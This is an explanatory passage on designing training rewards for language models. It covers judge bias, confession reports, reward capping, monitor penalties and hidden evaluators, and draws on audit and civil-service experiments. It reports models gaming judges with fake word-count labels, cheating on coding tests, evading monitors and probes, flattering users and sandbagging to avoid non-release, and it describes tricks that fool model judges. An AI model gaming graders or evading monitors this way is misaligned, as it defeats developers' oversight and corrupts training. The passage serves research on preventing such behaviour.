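The crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. A developer who used the crowd workers' verdicts as a training score would have favored the style with the most errors. The cautious answers may have been more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims, but length doesn't explain why the crowd workers missed so many more errors in the assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks aren't strictly unbiased.

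*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference in reward models. The researchers added a randomly chosen high or low confidence score to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher one, whether the answer was good or bad.

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after training on human preferences. The models stated a wide range of confidence levels before training but mostly high ones afterwards, so their stated confidence gave users less help in deciding which answers to check.

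These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and current evaluators may be less biased. The side effect that Moonshot AI described in 2025 suggests that a written rubric can also push models toward assertive wording, even when the rubric is meant to stop self-praise.

### Scoring confidence against outcomes

Leng and colleagues tried deleting the confidence score before the reward model reads the answer, then using it separately:

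reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence here runs from 0 to 1. If the recent average score is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer scores above the recent average.

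Compared with ordinary training, this method reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved. It needs no stored answers. But it compares confidence with the reward model's score rather than with whether the answer is correct. Because the adjustment grows linearly with confidence, a model does best by stating 100% whenever its expected score is even slightly above average.

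The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, doesn't reward such exaggeration. It requires knowing whether the answer was right:

$\text{penalty} = (c - o)^2$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence, and $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
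|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Overstating or understating confidence increases the average penalty. If $p$ is the true chance of being right and $c$ is the stated confidence, the average penalty is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$. Only the second term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$.

Used alone, the penalty has an obvious loophole. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and pay no penalty. Developers can close the loophole by also rewarding correct answers:

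$\text{reward} = o - (c - o)^2$

A model that states its true chance $p$ of being right then gets an average reward of $p^2$, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance honestly. Guessing also gets a lower average reward than under pass-or-fail scoring. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average of 0.01 if the model states 10% confidence, and −0.63 if it states 90%.

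The method works best where a checker can determine whether an answer is right. If a model judge decides instead, the stated confidence becomes a forecast of the judge's verdict. A model that has learned to fool the judge could then state 95% confidence in a wrong answer, and the forecast would be accurate. Long answers are also a problem, because the user can't tell from one number which of twenty facts is doubtful.

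### A separate report that earns points only for honesty

Many requests have no stored answer, and a user may also need to know about things other than accuracy, such as whether the model took a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for these cases. After answering, the model receives a further message requesting a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

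A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so if a model cheats on a task and admits to cheating, it keeps the reward for the task and earns another for the admission. In Prendergast and Topel's analysis, the supervisor reports honestly for a similar reason when nobody's pay depends on the report.

The reward model for the report can make mistakes too, so the method depends on honesty being the easier way to score well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, illustrate this with a hard programming task. Suppose an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favors the trick. Denying the trick in the report might also work 50% of the time, but the model can support an admission by pointing to the trick in its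 code. If the report's reward model accepts true admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick scores higher than denying it.

OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. Users asked for texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the model learned to falsely claim success by putting labels such as "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. This fooled the judge more often as training went on. The same judge also scored the reports, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

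In broader tests designed to provoke bad behavior, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, including those without a violation. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training mattered mostly when the model had done something wrong. Training made the model more likely to list the behavior as a failure to follow instructions, instead of just expressing uncertainty about it. Results appeared to get worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose because a high score would prevent its release. In most of the missed cases, which the researchers consider borderline, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did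 not say why.

According to OpenAI, most failures to confess happen when the instructions are ambiguous or the model doesn't realize it has made a mistake. Confessions are therefore better suited to deliberate shortcuts than to honest errors, such as a wrong date that the model treats as correct. Scoring the model's confidence against outcomes can help with those errors, because a model can learn that it is often wrong about dates without knowing which dates are wrong.

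OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and tested it only on a small scale. If developers threw out every answer that came with an admission of cheating and trained on the rest, they would reinforce any cheating the model had not admitted. But if they never used the reports to change the reward for the answer, the model would still have the same incentive to write "(12)" after a sentence with a different number of words.

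## Replacing human raters with model judges

When users rate the answers to their own questions, the person an answer flatters also decides its score. A firm with this problem could give the decision to someone who gains nothing from the flattery. The equivalent rule for training is that anyone an answer could flatter should not score it.

Following this rule means keeping three roles apart. The user asks the question and often hopes for a particular answer. The rater scores the answer. The designer of the reward decides what earns a high score. Some common arrangements merge these roles:

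| Arrangement | Who asks | Who scores | Who decides what scores well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up clicks in a chatbot | User | The same user | The same user |
| Crowd workers who chat with a model and pick the better reply, as in HH-RLHF | Crowd worker | The same crowd worker | Largely the crowd worker |
| Hired raters who read other people's conversations and follow written instructions | User | Rater | Developer |
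| A model judge with a fixed rubric | User | Model judge | Developer |
| A model that writes the rubric and then grades with it | User | Model judge | Model judge |

Hired raters and model judges can both keep the roles separate, so the rule by itself doesn't favor models over people.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audited

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the value of this separation in the Indian state of Gujarat, alongside the inspection experiment described earlier. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In principle, auditors risked losing their license for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, less than the measurements usually cost, so some auditors probably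 didn't take them.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

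Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so selecting better auditors doesn't explain the change. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

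The researchers introduced the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without the engineers' checks, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor. If assignment weren't random, auditors could still get more work by being known as lenient.

A developer who tries several judges and keeps whichever gives their model the highest marks is in much the same position as the plants, which could dismiss strict auditors, though the model itself can't dismiss a judge. The more important difference is that the auditors had a reason to misreport, which the reform weakened. The crowd workers whom Sharma and colleagues hired had no reason to want misconceptions confirmed, but some convincing answers still misled them. The audit experiment therefore supports taking scoring away from users and rechecking some scores, but it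 can't show whether the new rater should be a person or a model.

### How training on AI feedback works

*Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that Anthropic used the written principles described earlier to train a relatively harmless assistant without any human ratings of harm. One motive was speed, since developers no longer had to collect new human ratings when they changed the objective. The basic procedure is the same as RLHF, but with a model judge in place of the human rater. The judge reads the prompt, two answers and a principle or rubric, and picks the better answer. Developers then train the reward model on the judge's choices.

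Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that feedback from a model judge worked about as well as human feedback for writing summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. It could improve a model even when the judge was an exact copy of that model from before the training. Having the judge score each answer directly worked better than using a reward model.

Developers now use model judges in both ways. Lambert describes how the tools for cheap comparisons were later used to test models and to assign rewards based on rubrics. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use judges to select answers and supply training rewards, as well as to test finished models. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, GPT-4o compares each answer to a factual question with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The paper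 warns that a weaker judge may accept long wrong answers, which would mislead the model in training.

Low cost explains much of this popularity, but it doesn't make a judge any harder to influence. The argument that model judges reduce influence activity needs three further premises:

- Model judges are harder to sway than people.
- Developers can find and correct the judges' errors.
- The judges' errors are independent of the trained model's errors.

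### Are model judges harder to sway?

Some irrelevant information affects people more than it affects models. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an experiment, based on a real war crimes case, that varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strongly precedent favored one side. Sympathy for the defendant had influenced human judges, although it was legally irrelevant. It did not affect the language models, whose decisions were otherwise much like the judges'.

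In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models rated the logic of news comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. The researchers varied only the label identifying each comment's author. People rated fallacious comments much higher when they were labeled as written by a human, but the labels made no clear difference to the models' ratings.

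| Evaluator | Fallacious comments | Sound comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, label names a human author | 3.35 | 3.84 | 0.49 |
| People, no label | 2.40 | 3.84 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 | 3.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 3.38 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19 | 2.85 | 0.66 |

People rated sound comments about the same under every label, so the table uses their overall average. People who saw no label separated good reasoning from bad better than any of the models did, so hiding the label from people would have worked better against this bias than replacing them. The models' resistance to the bias may not be general, since *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites a study in which both people and model judges trusted the same text more when its label named a human author.

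Wording aimed at the judge affects the scores that models give. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to wrong mathematical solutions and had 14 models score them from 0 to 5. They report detailed results for four judges on six sets of problems, or 24 combinations. Flattery raised the average score in 16 of these, appeals to authority raised it in 18, and suggesting that the judge had approved similar reasoning before raised it in 22.

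The increases were small. When they worked, flattery raised scores by an average of 1.2% and appeals to the judge's past decisions raised them by about 3.6%. These averages exclude cases where the wording had no effect or lowered the score. The judges were older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and larger models were not much more resistant. A small increase can still matter in training, because it determines which of two otherwise equal answers the model learns from.

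An ordinary explanation can mislead a model judge more than flattery can. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether an answer to a question about an image was correct. The models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers given without an explanation, but only 29.7% of those given with a plausible one. Deliberately persuasive arguments had almost the same effect (29.9%). How persuasive the wording sounded made no difference to how well it misled the judges.

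Two newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was misled on a separate set of questions. The study concerns images, and judges may do better when all the evidence is in text.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct comparison of model judges with people. People and models judged claims about COVID-19 after an exchange with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong verdict half the time. People reached the right verdict in 60.0% of sessions, but in only 49.3% of the 140 sessions where they started with the right verdict and the adviser argued against it. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right about 52% of the time, about what it would have scored by always believing the adviser. When two advisers argued for opposite sides, people, Qwen and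 GPT-4o each reached the right verdict about 70% of the time. GPT-4o did better than people, with 78.5% of its verdicts right, when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of a human participant.

Human experts can also be stricter than models. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared model and human grades for AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. The models gave higher scores than the human committee and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee had identified.

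Model judges seem less sensitive than people to sympathy and to a human author's name, but these studies give no reason to expect them to be better at resisting a plausible wrong argument. In training, resistance to such arguments matters more than resistance to flattery, because a rubric already withholds points for compliments but can't stop a judge from accepting a bad explanation.

### Finding and correcting a judge's errors

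Developers can test a model judge much more thoroughly than they can a human rater. They can have it grade the same answer a thousand times, changing one sentence each time, and it won't get tired or remember the earlier versions. If they find a weakness, they can retrain the judge.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in model judges by accident when a training run collapsed. Their model had stopped solving problems and was writing only a few words that introduced a solution. The judge marked these as correct, although it had the correct answer for comparison. In tests, some large open models accepted one such empty answer 60–90% of the time. Some leading commercial models rarely made this mistake on one set of general questions, but none of the general-purpose models tested was fully immune.

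To fix this, the researchers kept only the opening sentence from each of 20,000 solutions, labeled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples for a judge. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, even of kinds missing from the new examples, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human graders. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped a great deal. This is another form of blinding, and it is possible here because the judge can compare the answer with a stored one.

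Other weaknesses have proved harder to correct. Telling judges to watch for persuasion only partly reduced the effect that Hwang and colleagues measured. Cai and colleagues tried warning the judges and having them solve the question first, but neither worked reliably. They found that explanations made judges miss many more wrong answers but also made them less likely to reject correct ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points and a developer might not notice the problem. Developers should therefore measure the two kinds of error separately.

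Correcting a judge's bias sometimes also discards information. Judges that compare two answers often favor one position, so developers can ask twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a changed choice as a tie. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that their judges changed their choice on 55.4% of pairs. Counting those pairs as ties removes the simple preference for a position, but it leaves no verdict to train on for more than half of the pairs.

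### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

Suppose a model writes that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and the judge would have given the same answer. The judge marks the claim correct without any persuasion, and training reinforces it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when strong models graded weaker ones, they consistently overestimated the weaker models' accuracy because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

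In the extreme case, the judge is a copy of the model. Lee and colleagues succeeded with such a judge on summaries and dialogue, where a model may recognize a better answer than it usually writes. But a copy will usually be no help on a factual question that the model consistently gets wrong.

Judges may also prefer text from related models. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families compare answers written by other models, including smaller models from each judge's own family. A judge may pick its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family. For example, answers from the Yi family got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and adjusting for human ratings of the answers did not shrink the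 effect.

Familiarity may explain much of this preference. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each piece of text from their own family. When the researchers allowed for how predictable each answer was to the judge, their estimate of family preference fell by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

Not every study finds a family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested for one among three model families and found none. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for model-written text but show no detectable preference for their own.

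For training, a judge's preference for predictable wording would be a more serious problem than a bias toward its own model family. When all the answers in a group come from the same model, a bonus for that model's family raises every score equally, and subtracting the group average removes it. A preference for predictable wording doesn't cancel in this way, because some of the model's answers are more predictable than others. If models from every developer share this preference, choosing a judge from a different family won't remove it.

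### Panels of judges

Developers can also combine judges from several companies and take a majority vote. If each judge is usually right and their errors are independent, a panel becomes more accurate as it grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, using a standard formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$n = \dfrac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,c}$

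Here $k$ is the number of judges and $c$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges are worth nine votes if their errors are independent ($c$ = 0), but only one if they all make the same errors ($c$ = 1). Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 on the main task, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

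| Task | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| The same task with different texts | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Which explanation of events is likelier | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Which of two answers is better | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because developers need correct answers to find out which judge is best. Using a panel also protects them from choosing a bad judge. On the main task, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 percentage points less than the panel.

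Choosing judges from different developers helped surprisingly little. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent votes on the first three tasks.

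Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, since developers use much of the same public text, but Kohli didn't test it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even a different kind of model, built for making decisions, made errors in the same places as language models. The researchers list shared training among the possible causes, along with overly literal reading of the criteria and disagreement among the human raters, but say their data can't distinguish between them.

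Correlated errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy than they look. On Kohli's main task, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. If developers had asked people to check only the questions on which the judges disagreed, the check would have missed all 29 errors.

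The disputed cases are also hard for people. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used two model judges to grade answers to riddles from many cultures. Human graders disagreed on 27% of the cases that divided the judges, over eight times the rate on other cases, so one person's opinion may not settle a disputed case. In Gujarat, the engineers remeasured a random sample of readings, whether or not anything looked wrong. Developers could likewise have experts recheck a random sample of a panel's verdicts. This would find some of the errors that all the judges share, which developers could then use to retrain the judges.

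## Making persuasion pay less: weaker rewards, hidden evaluators and changing criteria

Plausible wrong answers mislead both people and model judges, so developers may also want to reduce what a model gains by misleading them. Organizations reduce the gains from influence by lowering the stakes. For example, the large Japanese firms that Milgrom and Roberts described paid similar salaries and promoted by seniority. In Powell's model, lowering the stakes reduces influence, and headquarters still gets all the information.

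Weaker rewards may also make people work less hard. AI training involves the same trade-off, because one score rewards both flattery and accuracy.

### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers usually weaken the reward with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the standard version. For a whole answer, it amounts to

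training reward = score − η × log(current probability / starting probability)

The two probabilities are those of the current model and the starting model writing this answer, and η sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the starting model would write an answer once in 1,000 attempts and the current model would write it once in 10. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so the answer loses 0.46 points if η is 0.1 and 0.046 points if η is 0.01.

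In the idealized case behind the reweighting formula from Shapira and colleagues, β equals 1/η. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes 20% of the time and, independently, checks its facts 20% of the time. Agreeing earns 1 extra point and checking earns 2. After training, the formula gives:

| η | Agrees with mistakes | Checks its facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 93% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | 29% | 40% |

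Raising η from 0.5 to 2 prevents most of the increase in agreement, but also most of the increase in fact-checking.

A stronger penalty can still improve a model's answers if much of the score the model gains late in training is undeserved. Fu and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient η from 0.01 to 0.1 while training a two-billion-parameter model. The answers then got lower scores from the reward model, but a separate model used as a judge preferred them more often.

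Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outputs get enormously inflated scores. If the reward model overrates an answer by 50 points, a penalty of 0.46 barely reduces the gain.

### Capped rewards

A cap limits what such an answer can earn. The simplest version replaces any score above a ceiling, such as 5, with the ceiling:

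training reward = min(score, 5)

Fu and colleagues recommend a smoother version. They take an answer's score $s$, subtract the score $s_{\text{ref}}$ of an answer from the starting model, and convert the gap to a number between 0 and 1:

$r = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - s_{\text{ref}})}}$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the result is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the new answer to the old one. A trick that raises the new answer's score by one point adds 0.23 to its reward if the two answers were level, but only about 0.01 if the new answer was already 4 points ahead.

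The cap mostly discourages tricks that push an already high score higher. It does little to discourage a compliment that earns the first point, where the curve is steepest. Fu and colleagues found that training on low scores is relatively safe, but that might not hold for a reward model that favors agreement from the start.

They trained copies of the same small model with different versions of the reward. A model judge then compared the trained copies' answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2, with an adjustment for length, and graded the copies on a second benchmark, MT-Bench.

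| Reward used in training | Preferred to the starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Smooth cap | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling followed the running average, so it rose with the scores. The cap may also help less in practice than it did in these runs, which used a weak drift penalty (η = 0.005). A stronger penalty might have prevented some of the damage when the unmodified score led to collapse.

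In further tests with the unmodified score, two of four models collapsed and a third gradually got worse, while the fourth improved steadily with or without the cap. The smooth cap kept the three vulnerable models stable, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it barely improved each model's best version during training. It also helped less with GRPO, a training method that doesn't use a score-estimating network. Fu and colleagues think much of the cap's benefit comes from stabilizing that network. That benefit would have little to do with persuasion.

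### Stopping early

Developers can also apply the reward for less time. They save copies of the model during training and keep the one with the highest reference score:

$t^{*} = \arg\max_t\, G(t)$

Here $G(t)$ is the reference score after $t$ training steps, and $t^{*}$ is the step at which it peaks. *Rubric Dropout* recounts that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern for reward models in 2022 and found that the reference score rises, peaks and then falls as training continues.

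Training on rubrics can also raise a model's reference score and then lower it. *Rubric Dropout* reports that when an eight-billion-parameter model was trained on science rubrics in the ordinary way, its reference score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Stopping near the peak would have avoided a loss of more than 21 points. The judge that supplied the reference score cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, but it was needed only once every 20 steps.

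A cap on the reward makes it less critical to stop training at the right time. Fu and colleagues found that with the smooth cap, the training reward leveled off while the answers were still good, so a developer could use that reward to decide when to stop. They consider this the cap's main advantage.

Early stopping works less well against influence that is rewarded from the first training step. In the reweighting formula, agreement with users' mistakes starts to increase as soon as training begins. An overall reference score can keep rising meanwhile if accuracy improves on other questions. Developers therefore need to measure sycophancy separately, and may have to stop before the overall score peaks.

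### Penalties for detected influence

Developers can subtract points when they detect an attempt to exploit the reward, instead of weakening the whole reward. In a firm, a fine for lobbying resembles the direct payments for effort that Milgrom and Roberts rank last, since both tie pay to how people spend their time. The firm has to detect the lobbying to impose the fine, and the fine may discourage employees from sharing useful information.

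Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested such penalties on a four-billion-parameter model. They built three tasks with loopholes that let the model cheat on programming tests, agree with patients' wrong guesses about a diagnosis, or invent details in biographies. During training, a monitor flagged suspicious answers and the program subtracted points for them. The monitor was either a model judge or a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

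Simple penalties mostly failed. In the programming task, most runs still ended in cheating, and the model learned to write answers that the monitor missed. The monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these worked at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn.

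Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating. But when a probe did the monitoring, these penalties also encouraged the model to change its internal activity so that the probe no longer detected the cheating. In one of the harshest setups, 40% of runs ended with a model whose answers were almost all wrong.

The medical task is the closest to influence activity, because its reward gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. A simple penalty based on a judge reduced this sycophancy somewhat, while one based on a probe did not. Wong and colleagues then used a more capable judge, flagged more answers and added easier questions. Sycophancy fell by 23 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the half credit. The answers were as accurate as before. The same changes also stopped the model from inventing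 biographical details. Wong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without reducing performance, which is more pessimistic than their medical result suggests.

One reason for a firm to avoid payments is their cost, but points in training are free. Penalties still belong near the bottom of the list because the monitor that detects flattery is another evaluator, and a penalty gives the model a reason to mislead it. Criteria that never reward flattery are safer because nobody has to detect it.

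Developers can also make honest work more likely to be rewarded. When Wong and colleagues used easier programming problems, which the model could solve properly more often, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. Using easier problems requires no monitor, although the model may learn less from them.

### Civil servants with a hidden evaluator

Hiding the evaluator's identity makes influence harder to target without withholding any information from the evaluator. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* with 3,785 college graduates employed by rural townships in two Chinese provinces. These employees had two-year contracts, and a good evaluation could help them get a permanent post. Each had two supervisors of equal rank, a party leader and an administrative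 leader.

The researchers randomly chose one supervisor as each employee's evaluator, and only that supervisor's rating counted. They told two thirds of the employees at the start of the year which supervisor it was, and told the others only at the end. They didn't tell the supervisors.

Because the choice was random, the two supervisors should have given similar ratings on average unless employees treated them differently. VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary by the researchers, gives the results on a scale from 1 to 7:

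| | Evaluator known | Evaluator hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's rating minus the other supervisor's | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Average rating from colleagues | 5.12 | 5.34 |

Employees had little reason to court their coworkers, whose ratings didn't count toward promotion. De Janvry and colleagues compare the improvement to the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Employees with a hidden evaluator also earned about 2.3% more, which the researchers attribute to performance bonuses. About a quarter of the employees left the sample, mostly because they or a supervisor changed posts, but hiding the evaluator didn't affect how many left.

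Much of the influence activity was real work. Employees who knew which supervisor would evaluate them reported that more of their tasks came from that supervisor, and they improved more in the areas that supervisor valued. The evidence for flattery is indirect. Hiding the evaluator's identity made employees 3 percentage points less likely to name their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job.

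In an earlier version of the paper, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2021) argue that employees with a hidden evaluator did not simply flatter both supervisors, because doing so would not have raised colleagues' ratings or bonuses tied to measures such as night shifts.

### When hiding the evaluator works

Suppose one of two supervisors will rate an employee. An hour of work that both value raises either one's rating by 0.10, while an hour spent pleasing one supervisor raises only that supervisor's rating, by 0.15. An employee who knows which supervisor will do the rating gains more by pleasing that person. If the employee doesn't know, and each supervisor is equally likely, an hour spent pleasing one of them adds only 0.075 on average, so the employee does better to spend it on work that both value.

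Masking works only if the evaluators agree about merit but differ in what flatters them. If they disagreed about which work was useful, hiding which one would evaluate it would discourage useful work as well as flattery. If polished slides impressed both evaluators, employees would still gain by polishing slides.

Hiding the evaluator can also leave a bias in place if the bias doesn't depend on what employees do. In the Chinese experiment, evaluators rated employees from their own home county about 0.19 points higher when the employees knew who would evaluate them, but no higher when the evaluator was hidden. If evaluators had favored people from home regardless of what those employees did, hiding the evaluator should have made no difference. de Janvry and colleagues conclude that the favoritism probably came from the employees' own efforts to use the connection.

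In training, the condition is stricter. A model doesn't need to know who will score its next answer, because over thousands of answers it learns what raises the average score. Suppose developers randomly choose one of two judges for each prompt, and certain features change the score like this:

| Feature of the answer | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct warning | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
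| An appeal to authority that only A likes | +0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |
| A compliment that A likes and B dislikes | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| A confident tone that both like | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

The civil servants had limited time, so halving the reward for flattery could make other work more attractive. But a model can add an appeal to authority to an answer that already contains the correct warning, and it still gains 0.3 points on average. Choosing judges at random removes the incentive completely only if whatever raises one judge's score lowers the other's by the same amount. Both judges like the confident tone, so it raises the expected score as much as it would with a single judge, and the overlap in model judges' errors suggests that such shared biases are common.

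Developers can also hide the criteria. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyze a worker who doesn't know which of two tasks will earn more. The uncertainty discourages the worker from concentrating on the easier task but exposes them to more risk. Developers don't have to compensate a model for risk, though less predictable scores can make its training noisier.

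### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* applies this idea by scoring answers on a random part of the rubric at each training step. The score is

$R = \dfrac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it, and $m_k$ is 1 if the random draw keeps it. At least three criteria always remain. All answers to the same prompt face the same criteria in a given step, so their scores stay comparable.

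If half of the warfarin rubric's six criteria are dropped at random, one draw might keep the advice against ibuprofen (weight 1.0), the explanation of the bleeding risk (1.0) and the signs that need urgent care (0.7). The plain answer then scores 1, and the flattering answer scores 1.0/2.7, or 0.37. If another draw keeps the other three criteria, the plain answer scores 1.6/1.9, or 0.84, and the flattering one scores 0. The plain answer scores higher both times because it meets most of the criteria. A useless disclaimer that satisfies a single criterion earns points only when the draw keeps that criterion.

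The researchers trained models on medical and science rubrics. For the reference score, they used a stronger judge and questions from other benchmarks. The table shows results for their largest model, which has eight billion parameters. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
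| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised the late science score by up to 7 points but hardly changed the peaks, and it only slowed the decline that followed. In science, the reference score fell from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. In a longer run of two passes through the training data, the model trained with dropout stayed ahead. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

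Nearly all of these results come from single runs. The exception is a four-billion-parameter model in medicine, where 50% dropout gave a late score of 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Most of the medical gains are no larger than this 3.1-point difference between runs, so they may be due to chance. The 7-point gain in science is harder to explain that way.

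Repeated criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped similarly worded criteria and dropped each group as a whole. Late scores rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two medical runs.

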